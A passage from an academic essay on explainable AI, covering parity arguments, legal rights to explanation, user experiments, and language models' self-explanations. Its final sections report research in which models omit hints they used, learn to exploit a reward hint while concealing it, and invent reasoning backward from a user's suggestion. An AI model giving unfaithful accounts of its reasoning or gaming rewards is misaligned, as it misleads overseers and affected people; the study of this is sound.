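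Peters's second argument concerns where opaque judgements come from. It is easier to state using a distinction that *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* borrows from Anders Søgaard. A model has inference opacity when experts can't say why an input leads to an output, and training opacity when they can't say how its parameters resulted from the training data. An experienced doctor's intuition may have inference opacity, since the doctor can no longer say what prompted it. But it often began as explicit instruction that the doctor practised until it became automatic, and other people can examine that instruction. A neural network usually has both kinds of opacity. Peters admits that people absorb prejudices in the same way, so the argument supports trusting professional intuition only where the training was sound.

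### Hill on the form of the argument

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that people are as opaque as machines. He sets out the 2019 argument as follows:

1. Opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If they are, then it is a mistake to be concerned that they should be more transparent.
3. So the concern is a mistake.

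Hill rejects the second premise. He argues that how much we need to see depends on what might be hidden, which may be different in machines than in people. His extreme case is Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that carries out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips. A parole officer's hidden reasoning won't lead to anything like that. A more ordinary worry is discrimination. Zerilli and his co-authors replied to concerns about biased machines that people are biased too, and that compulsory software upgrades could do for machines what compulsory training does for professionals. Hill thinks this is a good answer if machines only repeat familiar prejudices, but not if they develop new ones and new ways to conceal them.

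He concludes that the standard should depend on how "stable, uniform, and safe" the hidden processes are. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar surroundings, whereas AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data for very different purposes.

This argument is more convincing about AI in general than about a particular tool. A scorer with fixed parameters will give the same file the same score every time, while two parole officers may disagree about it, and one officer may judge it differently on another day. By Hill's own test, a simple tool that a prison service has watched closely for twenty years might need no more transparency than an official does. He allows that there might be no relevant difference if AI were of one kind, evolved slowly, and had become as predictable as people through long observation. So his argument gives courts a reason to be stricter about new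 and unfamiliar systems.

Some demands for deeper explanation have little to do with how opaque people are, such as those that arise when a machine fails in a way that people don't. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, mentions that Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the highway. The explanation "It believed the moon was a traffic light" is short and is enough to predict that the car will slow down, but it doesn't help anyone prevent the mistake from happening again. A human driver who made this mistake could be told about the moon, but an engineer has to find out what in the software caused the confusion.

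A machine's goal may also differ from what its users think it is. Zerilli takes a model's goal as known, so that only its beliefs need explaining. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much patients would cost, as a stand-in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. "It believes that this patient doesn't need extra care" would have been a natural explanation, but a misleading one. Officials can also pursue the wrong goal, but their colleagues can ask them what they are trying to do. To find the algorithm's goal, someone had to examine what its developers had trained it to predict.

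### Justification without motivating reasons

Babic and colleagues agree with supporters of parity that people are opaque, but think this means we should stop looking for motivating reasons. Their model is an appeal court. An American appeal judge normally takes the facts as the trial court found them, and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. An appeal judge who suspects that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police still has to assess only whether the decision is justified. That depends on normative reasons, the considerations that actually count in favour of the decision.

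Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc methods are supposed to give motivating reasons but don't. If a bank refuses loans to Steve and Stacey, LIME may explain the refusals with different formulas, even though the same model made both decisions. They object that the explanation isn't faithful to the model. A readable model avoids this problem, so they favour readable models where those work. Graff argues instead that even a perfectly faithful explanation would reveal only causes.

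They also deny that understanding how an algorithm works is enough to make people trust it. Suppose a simple, readable algorithm allocates donated kidneys by sensible criteria, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. People would object to this algorithm because they can see exactly how it decides.

Babic and colleagues think the hospital should give patients a moral argument instead. If Tom asks why he is low on the waiting list for a kidney, the hospital should be able to defend his place on the list by citing relevant considerations, such as how badly he needs the organ, how likely the operation is to succeed, and how long he would live afterwards compared with other patients. The hospital might also hold that race must never count, whatever the consequences. People have to do this reasoning, because facts about past decisions can't settle which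 moral principle should take priority. Babic and colleagues conclude that people subject to such decisions need a right to a justification rather than an explanation.

Babic and colleagues' own example shows why the hospital may need both. They imagine a list of 100 patients, of whom 50 are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and 50 are black, in their twenties and in good health. The algorithm gives the white patients the first 50 places and the black patients, including Tom, the rest. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how this could be justifiable unless, perhaps, a fair lottery assigned the places. But an algorithm would divide the list this way whether it put the sickest patients first or white patients first. The hospital could say in both cases that sicker patients come first, but this justification would be honest only in the first case. If race must never count, somebody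 has to find out whether it did, which is a question about the algorithm's process.

The comparison with an appeal court has a similar gap. A trial judge writes an opinion, and the appeal judge reviews the reasons in it. An opaque model produces no opinion, so the hospital would be writing one for it. Even in court, motives sometimes matter. Babic and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it would matter if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

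Still, they are right that a prisoner may care more about whether a refusal is defensible than about what produced it. Peters (2024) defends XAI on related grounds in *Living with Uncertainty*, arguing that it can supply public reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs in science, where conclusions from data always carry some risk of error. Buijsman suggests avoiding the difficulty by changing the machine's job. He thinks people must be able to explain the final decision. If officials use an opaque system only for support, and can defend their decision without referring to it, the system itself can remain unexplained. This rules out arrangements in which the system in effect decides and a person merely checks the output.

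### What the law requires

Philosophers also disagree about whether people should have a legal right to an explanation of decisions made about them. Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, notes that many moral arguments for such a right seem to require information about reasons, which automated systems can hardly provide, and that this threatens the claim that the right exists. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Legislators have created several such rights anyway, and none depends on whether machines have reasons in Graff's sense.

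The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Babic and Cohen (2024) note that some scholars read this phrase as a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice confirmed that reading in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

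This ruling mainly serves interpretability, since its purpose is to let people understand a decision well enough to contest it. It rejects completeness as a way of meeting the duty. The words "actually applied" also require some process fidelity, but the example of changing the data is about outputs. The 22-year-old with one conviction could learn what to contest from the statement "you would not have been flagged at 25", which we could check without looking inside the scorer. The court also held that a company can't refuse to explain a decision solely by claiming that its method is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

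Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk systems, including many used in credit, hiring and policing. People can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies this article from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these systems, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would keep Article 86's date but postpone the rules that define a high-risk system, so the article's practical force in the meantime is uncertain.

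Article 86 also serves interpretability, but it requires less process fidelity than the court's ruling does. An organisation must explain what part the system played, but the article doesn't mention how the system computed its output. Its focus on the decision is close to Buijsman's view. An official who weighed a risk score against other evidence could satisfy much of the article by describing how they weighed it, even if nobody could explain the score.

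American credit law puts more weight on fidelity. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. Under the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that took its reasons from a surrogate model would therefore break the rule if the surrogate relied on a factor that the lender's own model ignored, however well the surrogate predicted refusals. In this respect the rule is closer to Rudin's position than to Zerilli's.

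The rule requires much less in the way of understanding. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so completeness isn't the aim. A lender also doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and it must disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. These are "reasons" in the sense of factors that affected the result. Canada's Bill C-27, which lapsed in January 2025, used similar language, proposing that organisations disclose "the reasons or principal factors" behind a prediction.

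Even when lenders must report factors they actually used, they have some choice over which ones. For scoring systems, the commentary lets a lender identify the principal reasons by finding where the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 10 for time in their current job. If people who only just passed averaged 30 and 25, the applicant's larger shortfall is in time in the job (15 points, compared with 10 for income). If all applicants averaged 40 and 22, the larger shortfall is in income (20 points, compared with 12 for time in the job). The lender could truthfully list either factor first, and that choice could affect whether the applicant stays in the job or looks for one that pays more.

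## What experiments show about people given explanations

An applicant can misunderstand the reasons given for a refusal even when they are true, so researchers have tested whether explanations help people predict a model's outputs, notice its mistakes or judge its decisions.

### Soundness and completeness in a music recommender

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) separately varied two of Zerilli's aims, which they called completeness ("the whole truth") and soundness ("nothing but the truth"). Soundness is close to process fidelity, because their soundest explanations described the algorithm that actually chose the songs.

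Seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight songs that a program had picked for them. The program found artists popular with similar listeners, then chose songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees. After each song, a researcher asked the participants why they thought the program had recommended it. They could consult explanations on paper.

To make the explanations less sound, the researchers described a single tree trained to imitate the 100 trees, or a tree that used only one feature, such as loudness. Both are surrogate models. To make the explanations less complete, they showed 5 or 10 similar listeners instead of 15 and left out an overview of the whole process. The least complete version also left out the program's confidence level.

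Kulesza and colleagues scored people's understanding of the program from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements about it from correct ones. Three of the four best scores came from the group whose explanations were both the most sound and the most complete. They had expected this group to be overwhelmed and a group given moderately sound and complete explanations to do best, but most people in the moderate group scored near the bottom.

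The researchers concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. People in the two groups given the most complete explanations named an average of 5.5 features that the program used and 4.6 that it didn't, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 in the other groups. Understanding of how the program picked artists rose with completeness and fell with soundness.

The fall may be misleading. No group received explanations that were low in both soundness and completeness, so everyone with the least sound explanations also had the most complete ones, while one of the two groups with the soundest explanations had the least complete. The apparent harm from soundness could therefore be a benefit of completeness. Each group also had only four or five people, and the scoring favoured those who had received more facts to repeat.

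The trust results show a risk in offering surrogates. People given complete but unsound explanations found them more worth the effort than the other groups did, yet three of these people gave the lowest trust ratings in the study. One couldn't understand why the explanations kept citing only loudness. This suspicion was correct, but people couldn't say what kind of fault they had found. When asked to rate accuracy and completeness separately, they gave ratings that differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. The group with unsound explanations even rated them as slightly more accurate than complete.

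People also added things that the explanations didn't contain. All 17 participants assumed at some point that the program used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a full list of its features. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) pair explanations to compensate for such mistaken inferences.

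### Readable models and their mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people benefit from the kind of readable model Rudin recommends. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Both versions made the same predictions for typical apartments, so only the presentation differed.

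The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. The rest guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions best. Those who could see all eight weights guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. Both groups had a complete and faithful explanation, but only the two-weight explanation was short enough to use. This supports both Zerilli's demand for brevity and Rudin's preference for small models.

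People who saw the model's two weights didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. On typical apartments, they would have made better estimates by accepting the model's predictions.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so it priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The most surprising result was that people who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave the same result. Rudin hopes that a judge who can read a model will find it easier to allow for what it leaves out. Here, participants who saw the weights knew the number of bedrooms and, in the two-feature version, could see that the model didn't use it, yet they allowed for it less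 than participants who couldn't see the weights.

The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, except when a message warned them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information and kept them from noticing how odd the apartment was. That explanation fits the effect of the warning, but the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two weights are too few to overload people. Perhaps a price also seems more reasonable when people can see the calculation behind it.

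Readable models can still help people find errors. The researchers designed the apartment with three bathrooms by looking at the model's weights and working out where it would fail. Reading the model helped experts who were searching for its weaknesses in advance, but not laypeople who were pricing one apartment after another. A court could use both findings by having experts read its risk tool before adopting it and having judges record their own view before they see a score.

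### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Simulatability is how well a person given an explanation can predict a model's outputs on new or altered inputs. It differs from output fidelity because it depends on how the person interprets the explanation. The explanation "It takes a long record as a sign of reoffending" matches the invented scorer for 90 of 100 people if a long record means three or more convictions. If a reader thinks a long record means five or more, and 10 of the flagged people aged 25 or over have three or four, that reader will predict only 80 results correctly.

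Zerilli's condition that an explanation must track a system's behaviour is partly a demand for simulatability, since he wants people to be able to predict that behaviour. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether people can do so with two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to classify whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The study collected 2,166 answers from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some of them took part twice.

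In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with the model's output and predicted the model's output for an altered version of the case, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

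This design prevented two easy ways to succeed. The explanations were never about the cases students had to predict, so they couldn't reveal the answers. In the forward test, the model was wrong as often as it was right, so students gained nothing by working out the correct answer and assuming the model agreed.

Hase and Bansal compared five methods. For each method, the table gives the change in accuracy (in percentage points) after students saw the explanations, and the students' average rating of how well the method showed the reasons for an output.

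| Method | What it shows | Change, income records | Change, film reviews | Rating out of 7, income records | Rating out of 7, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for five features | +11.3 | +1.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the output very probably stays the same | +5.0 | +1.7 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Decision boundary | Changes that would reverse the output | +5.3 | −1.9 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
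| Prototype | A similar example and the features that matter to the match | +1.7 | +3.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | +0.3 | +3.8 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

LIME's gain on income records is the only change in the table clearly different from zero, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by type of test instead, prototypes improved predictions about altered cases by 9.5 points. Only these two of their 20 comparisons reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and chance alone would produce about one. The prototype method adapts networks from Rudin's group that classify cases by comparing them with examples, so its success is slight evidence for process fidelity.

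A true explanation may not help people predict a model's output. In one case, the model rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and Anchor gave the presence of that word as the condition for the rating. Students then had to predict the output for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule applies only when "bittersweet" is present, so it gave students no basis for a prediction. Buijsman's definition of explanation excludes rules that cover only the case where their condition is met.

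The study also shows why Zerilli's weaker standard, predicting significantly better than chance, is too low. Chance was 50 percent, and before students saw any explanation they correctly predicted about 63 percent of the outputs for film reviews and 71 percent for income records. An explanation that added nothing would therefore meet this standard. A sensible test has to compare people's predictions with and without the explanation.

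Later studies have not always kept Hase and Bansal's controls. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) asked people to predict a model's outputs on texts while showing them explanations of the same texts. The model classified 80 to 90 percent of the texts correctly, so someone who ignored the explanations and classified every text correctly would have scored 80 to 90 percent. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for bird photographs, handles this better by scoring separately whether people choose the species that the model chose and whether they choose the right one.

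Some researchers now replace the human participants with models. *ConSim* (2025) uses a language model to predict another model's outputs from explanations, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a separate model to do so. This makes large tests inexpensive, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations. When they do, a good score is little evidence that the explanation would help a person. Researchers have also begun using human predictors to test language models' explanations of themselves.

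### Explanations that people like

The ratings in Hase and Bansal's table are a poor guide to the changes in accuracy. For income records, students rated the composite explanations almost as highly as LIME, although the composite explanations barely changed their accuracy. In the counterfactual test on film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A small positive relationship is possible, but asking people whether they like an explanation isn't enough to establish whether it helps them predict a model.

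This is a problem for much of the evidence in favour of folk-psychological explanations. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to watch short animations of traffic and explain what one car did. Each person wrote several kinds of explanation:

- A purpose explanation of why the car acted as it did to reach its goal.
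- A mechanistic explanation of what influenced the car.
- A counterfactual explanation of what changes would have made it act differently.
- A plain description of what it did.

Another 382 people then rated the explanations, apart from the plain descriptions, for detail, completeness and how satisfying they were.

In one animation, a car turned right and stopped for pedestrians. People gave 4.8 out of 5 to a purpose explanation, that the car wanted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe, and 4.78 to a mechanistic explanation that cited the waiting pedestrians and the sharp turn. Overall, people rated purpose and mechanistic explanations higher than counterfactual ones by about the same amount (0.09 and 0.10 in the statistical model), so purpose explanations had no advantage over mechanistic ones.

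A second analysis gave more support to explanations that cite purposes. The more an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher people rated its quality and trustworthiness, and this predicted the ratings better than any other feature. This was true even of explanations that the writers had meant to be mechanistic or counterfactual. Of the rated explanations, 73 percent mixed at least two kinds. Even when asked to describe what the car did, people used phrases such as "in order to" in 38 percent of their descriptions.

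The ratings were no different when the writers believed that a person was driving the car. This supports Zerilli's view that people readily accept explanations of machines in terms of goals. But the writers had seen only an animation and knew nothing about any driving software, so the ratings measure plausibility rather than fidelity. Gyevnar and colleagues also worry that after a crash, a company could use the language of intentions to draw attention away from its engineers.

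Gyevnar and colleagues' result doesn't show that counterfactual explanations are worse in general. They cite a 2023 study by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne about an app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. People found "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" more satisfying than a statement of what had put the person over the limit. Gyevnar and colleagues report that counterfactual explanations are also better at helping people predict such systems. They suggest that people treat a self-driving car, but not a simple app, as an agent. They leave open whether purpose explanations help anyone predict what a car will do.

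### Whether goals help people predict

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people can infer a program's goal from explanations of what it does. They trained four versions of a program to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They gave 100 people four kinds of explanation and asked them which goal the program was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

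| Explanation | Goals identified correctly | Average rating of how well it helped, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the program playing from a similar position | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards it expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of its next move | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of what influenced its next move | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the description of the next move almost as highly as the video, but they did little better than guessing when they used it. They rated the reward forecast lowest, yet their accuracy with it was the second highest. When people felt very confident about a goal they had inferred from the next move, they were right only 20.8 percent of the time.

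Towers and colleagues suspect that people who saw only the next move preferred to believe the program had a sensible goal. In 400 answers, they chose survival 144 times and losing a life 86 times, though each was correct 100 times. But they chose pills and ghosts, also a sensible goal, only 59 times, so this preference can't fully account for their answers. If people do tend to assume sensible goals, they will be slow to notice when a program has learned a bad one, which is when an explanation matters most.

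None of the four methods told people the goal. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, did tell them, and measured both prediction and satisfaction. In their study, 120 people watched a program play the strategy game StarCraft II and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. The participants were in four groups:

- One saw the game without explanations.
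- One learned which quantity each action was likely to increase.
- One learned the immediate reason for an action and the goal it served, for example that the program built supply depots to have more of them, because it aimed to destroy enemy units and buildings.
- One had a more detailed version of the same explanation.

The group given the shorter explanation with goals predicted about 5.5 of the 8 actions correctly, compared with 4.2 for the group given no explanation and 4.5 for the group told only about quantities. The group given the detailed version predicted about 5, which was not significantly different from the result for the shorter version, so there is no sign that the extra detail helped. People also found the shorter explanation more complete and satisfying than the one about quantities, but they didn't trust the program significantly more.

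This is the best evidence among these studies that explanations citing goals can help people predict a machine. But those explanations also contained more information about causes than the ones about quantities, and that information may have been what helped. The goal explanations also mentioned no beliefs, which limits what the study can show about risk tools, which Zerilli explains almost entirely in terms of beliefs. By contrast, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in the social sciences, reports that people explaining human actions favour desires over beliefs and leave out beliefs the listener can guess.

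### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies compares a belief-style explanation with a plain one containing the same information and measures both how much people like each and how well they predict with it. None has people judge whether decisions made about them were justified, which is the use Zerilli has in mind.

An experiment could fill both gaps by using a risk tool whose rule the researchers know. One group would read "the tool believes that people under 25 are likely to reoffend, and it aims to identify likely reoffenders". A second would read "the tool flags people under 25, and its purpose is to identify likely reoffenders", and a third would get no explanation. Everyone would predict the tool's output for altered records, look for a planted mistake, and write grounds for an appeal. Lawyers who didn't know which explanation each person had read could grade the appeals.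 People would rate the explanations separately, so the researchers could compare how much people liked an explanation with how well they did the tasks.

Some of the tools should be faulty, since the language of beliefs and goals is most likely to mislead people about faulty tools. The participants should include people who have faced decisions like these, because computer science students and online volunteers may read explanations differently.

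The experiment would also have to be large. If people predict 70 percent of outputs correctly with the plain wording, researchers would need roughly 1,250 independent answers per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point improvement. Hase and Bansal had 179 to 320 answers for each method in each comparison, so they could easily have missed a difference of that size.

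## When language models explain themselves

In the experiments described so far, researchers, volunteers or a separate program produced the explanations, but a language model can also write its own. If someone asks a chatbot why it rated a loan application as risky, it will give a fluent answer about the applicant's debts, perhaps with a remark about what it believed or was trying to do. This makes interpretability easy to achieve, but the stated reasons may not be true of the model.

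This problem didn't arise for Zerilli, who wrote about classifiers that learn from labelled examples. He took their good faith for granted because he thought them "not sophisticated enough to harbour deceptive motivations". Those classifiers also don't explain themselves. Their explanations come from a separate method like LIME, which isn't trained to please readers. But when a language model explains its own answer, the explanation is another output of the system that people are trying to check, and training has shaped both.

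### Reasoning before an answer and explanation after it

Many recent language models, called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are known as a chain of thought. A model can also explain an answer that it has already given. A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. The chain of thought can therefore affect the answer, while an explanation written afterwards can't.

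When a model explains an answer it has already given, the internal activity that led to the answer can still influence the explanation, so the explanation isn't necessarily a guess. But nothing in the procedure guarantees that the explanation describes that activity. The model may only be producing reasons that would make sense of the answer, as another model could.

Suppose a parole office gives a prisoner's file to a language model, which writes "three convictions, so the risk is high" and then its rating, "high". The sentence about convictions may have produced the rating, or the model might have written "high" anyway because of the prisoner's name. Researchers test for this by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews such tests, reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task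 and the structure of the reasoning, so a single percentage can't describe a model's faithfulness in general.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Another kind of test adds a cue to the prompt that might influence the model's answer, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed language models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations cited other reasons.

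Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, using six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Others involved misconduct, such as a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access to a system. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers assumed it had used the hint and checked whether its reasoning mentioned doing so.

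Claude mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases on average, and R1 in 39 percent, after an adjustment for switches that would have happened by chance. For hints that involved misconduct, the figures were 20 and 29 percent. The models don't seem to have left out the hint for lack of space, because reasoning that omitted it was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six settings where it could earn a reward by picking a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. It learned to do this more than 99 percent of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2 percent of cases.

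*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) warns that searching a model's reasoning for the hint can mislead, since a model may mention a hint that had no influence on it. The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might, for example, lead a model to look for arguments for the suggested answer. If the model writes those arguments down and then follows them, its reasoning describes part of what happened. In Zerilli's terms, the explanation is incomplete, but what it includes may satisfy process fidelity.

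An omission of this kind can harm a decision subject as much as a falsehood. Suppose the prisoner's file contains an officer's remark that "this one will be back", and the model would have given a low rating without it. The model's explanation mentions only the prisoner's offence and conduct. Every sentence in it may be true, but the prisoner will base an appeal on the offence and conduct instead of challenging the remark that decided the rating.

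Chen's figures come from models released in early 2025, and later models may behave differently. According to *Lie to Me*, an earlier comparison found reasoning models substantially more faithful than models that don't reason in writing, though it used only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. Newer models also follow such hints less often, so researchers have fewer cases to examine. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it wrote that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

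### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint tests compare what a model writes with how its outputs change. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic were able to compare what Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote with its internal activity, using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal steps that lead to an output.

The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. The graph showed two paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school.

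Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but learned to add separately, as training adjusted its weights until its answers were right. Nothing in that training required the explanation to match the method, so there's no need to suppose that the model was hiding anything.

The schoolbook explanation has perfect output fidelity on every sum the model gets right. It's also short, so it would meet both of Zerilli's conditions on those sums. And it justifies the answer, since anyone who follows the steps can confirm that 36 + 59 is 95. It fails only as a description of the process, which matters to someone who wants to know where the model will make mistakes. A method that combines a rough estimate with a last digit will probably go wrong on different sums from a method that carries the 1.

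Reasoning written before the answer can also be invented. The same paper describes a problem in which the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, but couldn't work out the cosine. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, the graph showed the model working backwards from the suggestion. It wrote 0.8 for the cosine, because five times 0.8 is 4, as though it had calculated the value. A test that altered the written steps might well have counted this reasoning as faithful, because the final answer did depend on the 0.8, even though the model had derived the 0.8 from the user's suggestion.

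These cases show that an explanation can be fluent and useful for prediction but wrong about the process. They can't establish how often this happens, because they are single cases from one model and the graphs come from an approximate copy of it.

### Predicting a model from its own explanations

Even if self-explanations are unreliable as descriptions of a process, they might still help people predict what a model will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) with 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. In one task, a model read a description of a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer about a second patient from the same dataset, who differed in at most two respects. They made each prediction with and without the explanation.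 The study used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas.

Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictors are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 80 percent with them, the result is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 33 percent. Zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative number means they made the predictions less accurate.

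All 18 models' explanations helped the predictors, raising their accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11 to 37 percent of the possible improvement. The results were similar when the predictors read a model's written reasoning instead of the explanation it gave to users. The benefit varied widely by subject, from 6 percent for moral dilemmas to 43 percent for diabetes.

Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted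 the second choice wrongly and had no reason to suspect that sex mattered.

The wider results don't support reading this case as an attempt to hide a bias, although it looks like one. When the models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in sex, race or age didn't. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features that mattered to the task.

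Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if another model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations still did better for every family, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points of the possible improvement. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own workings, but the advantage is small. For the GPT-5 family, where it was largest, self-explanations achieved 35.9 percent of the possible improvement and the substitutes 31.7 percent, so another model given only the question and the answer could supply almost nine tenths of the benefit.

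The predictors in this study were language models, and people might use the explanations differently. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports a two-stage test of this kind with both human users and model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive. Both studies measure simulatability, so they can show that an explanation matches what a model does. But a model's account of schoolbook addition would also score perfectly, even if the model added numbers another way.

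A stricter test requires researchers to know in advance what drives the model's decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) trained models to choose between options according to particular weights, such as how much natural light should count against quiet surroundings in choosing an apartment. The weights were arbitrary, so the models couldn't work them out from common sense, but they could report them with some accuracy. Further training made the reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to some decisions that the models hadn't learned in this way. These weights are close to what Baum and colleagues want Herbert to know about a hiring system, namely how strongly each reason counts. But they describe the relation between inputs and choices, so a report of them can be accurate without describing the model's internal steps.

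### Whether good faith is still a safe assumption

Good faith is still a reasonable assumption for the risk scorers Zerilli had in mind, because a scorer that outputs only a number cannot give false reasons for it.

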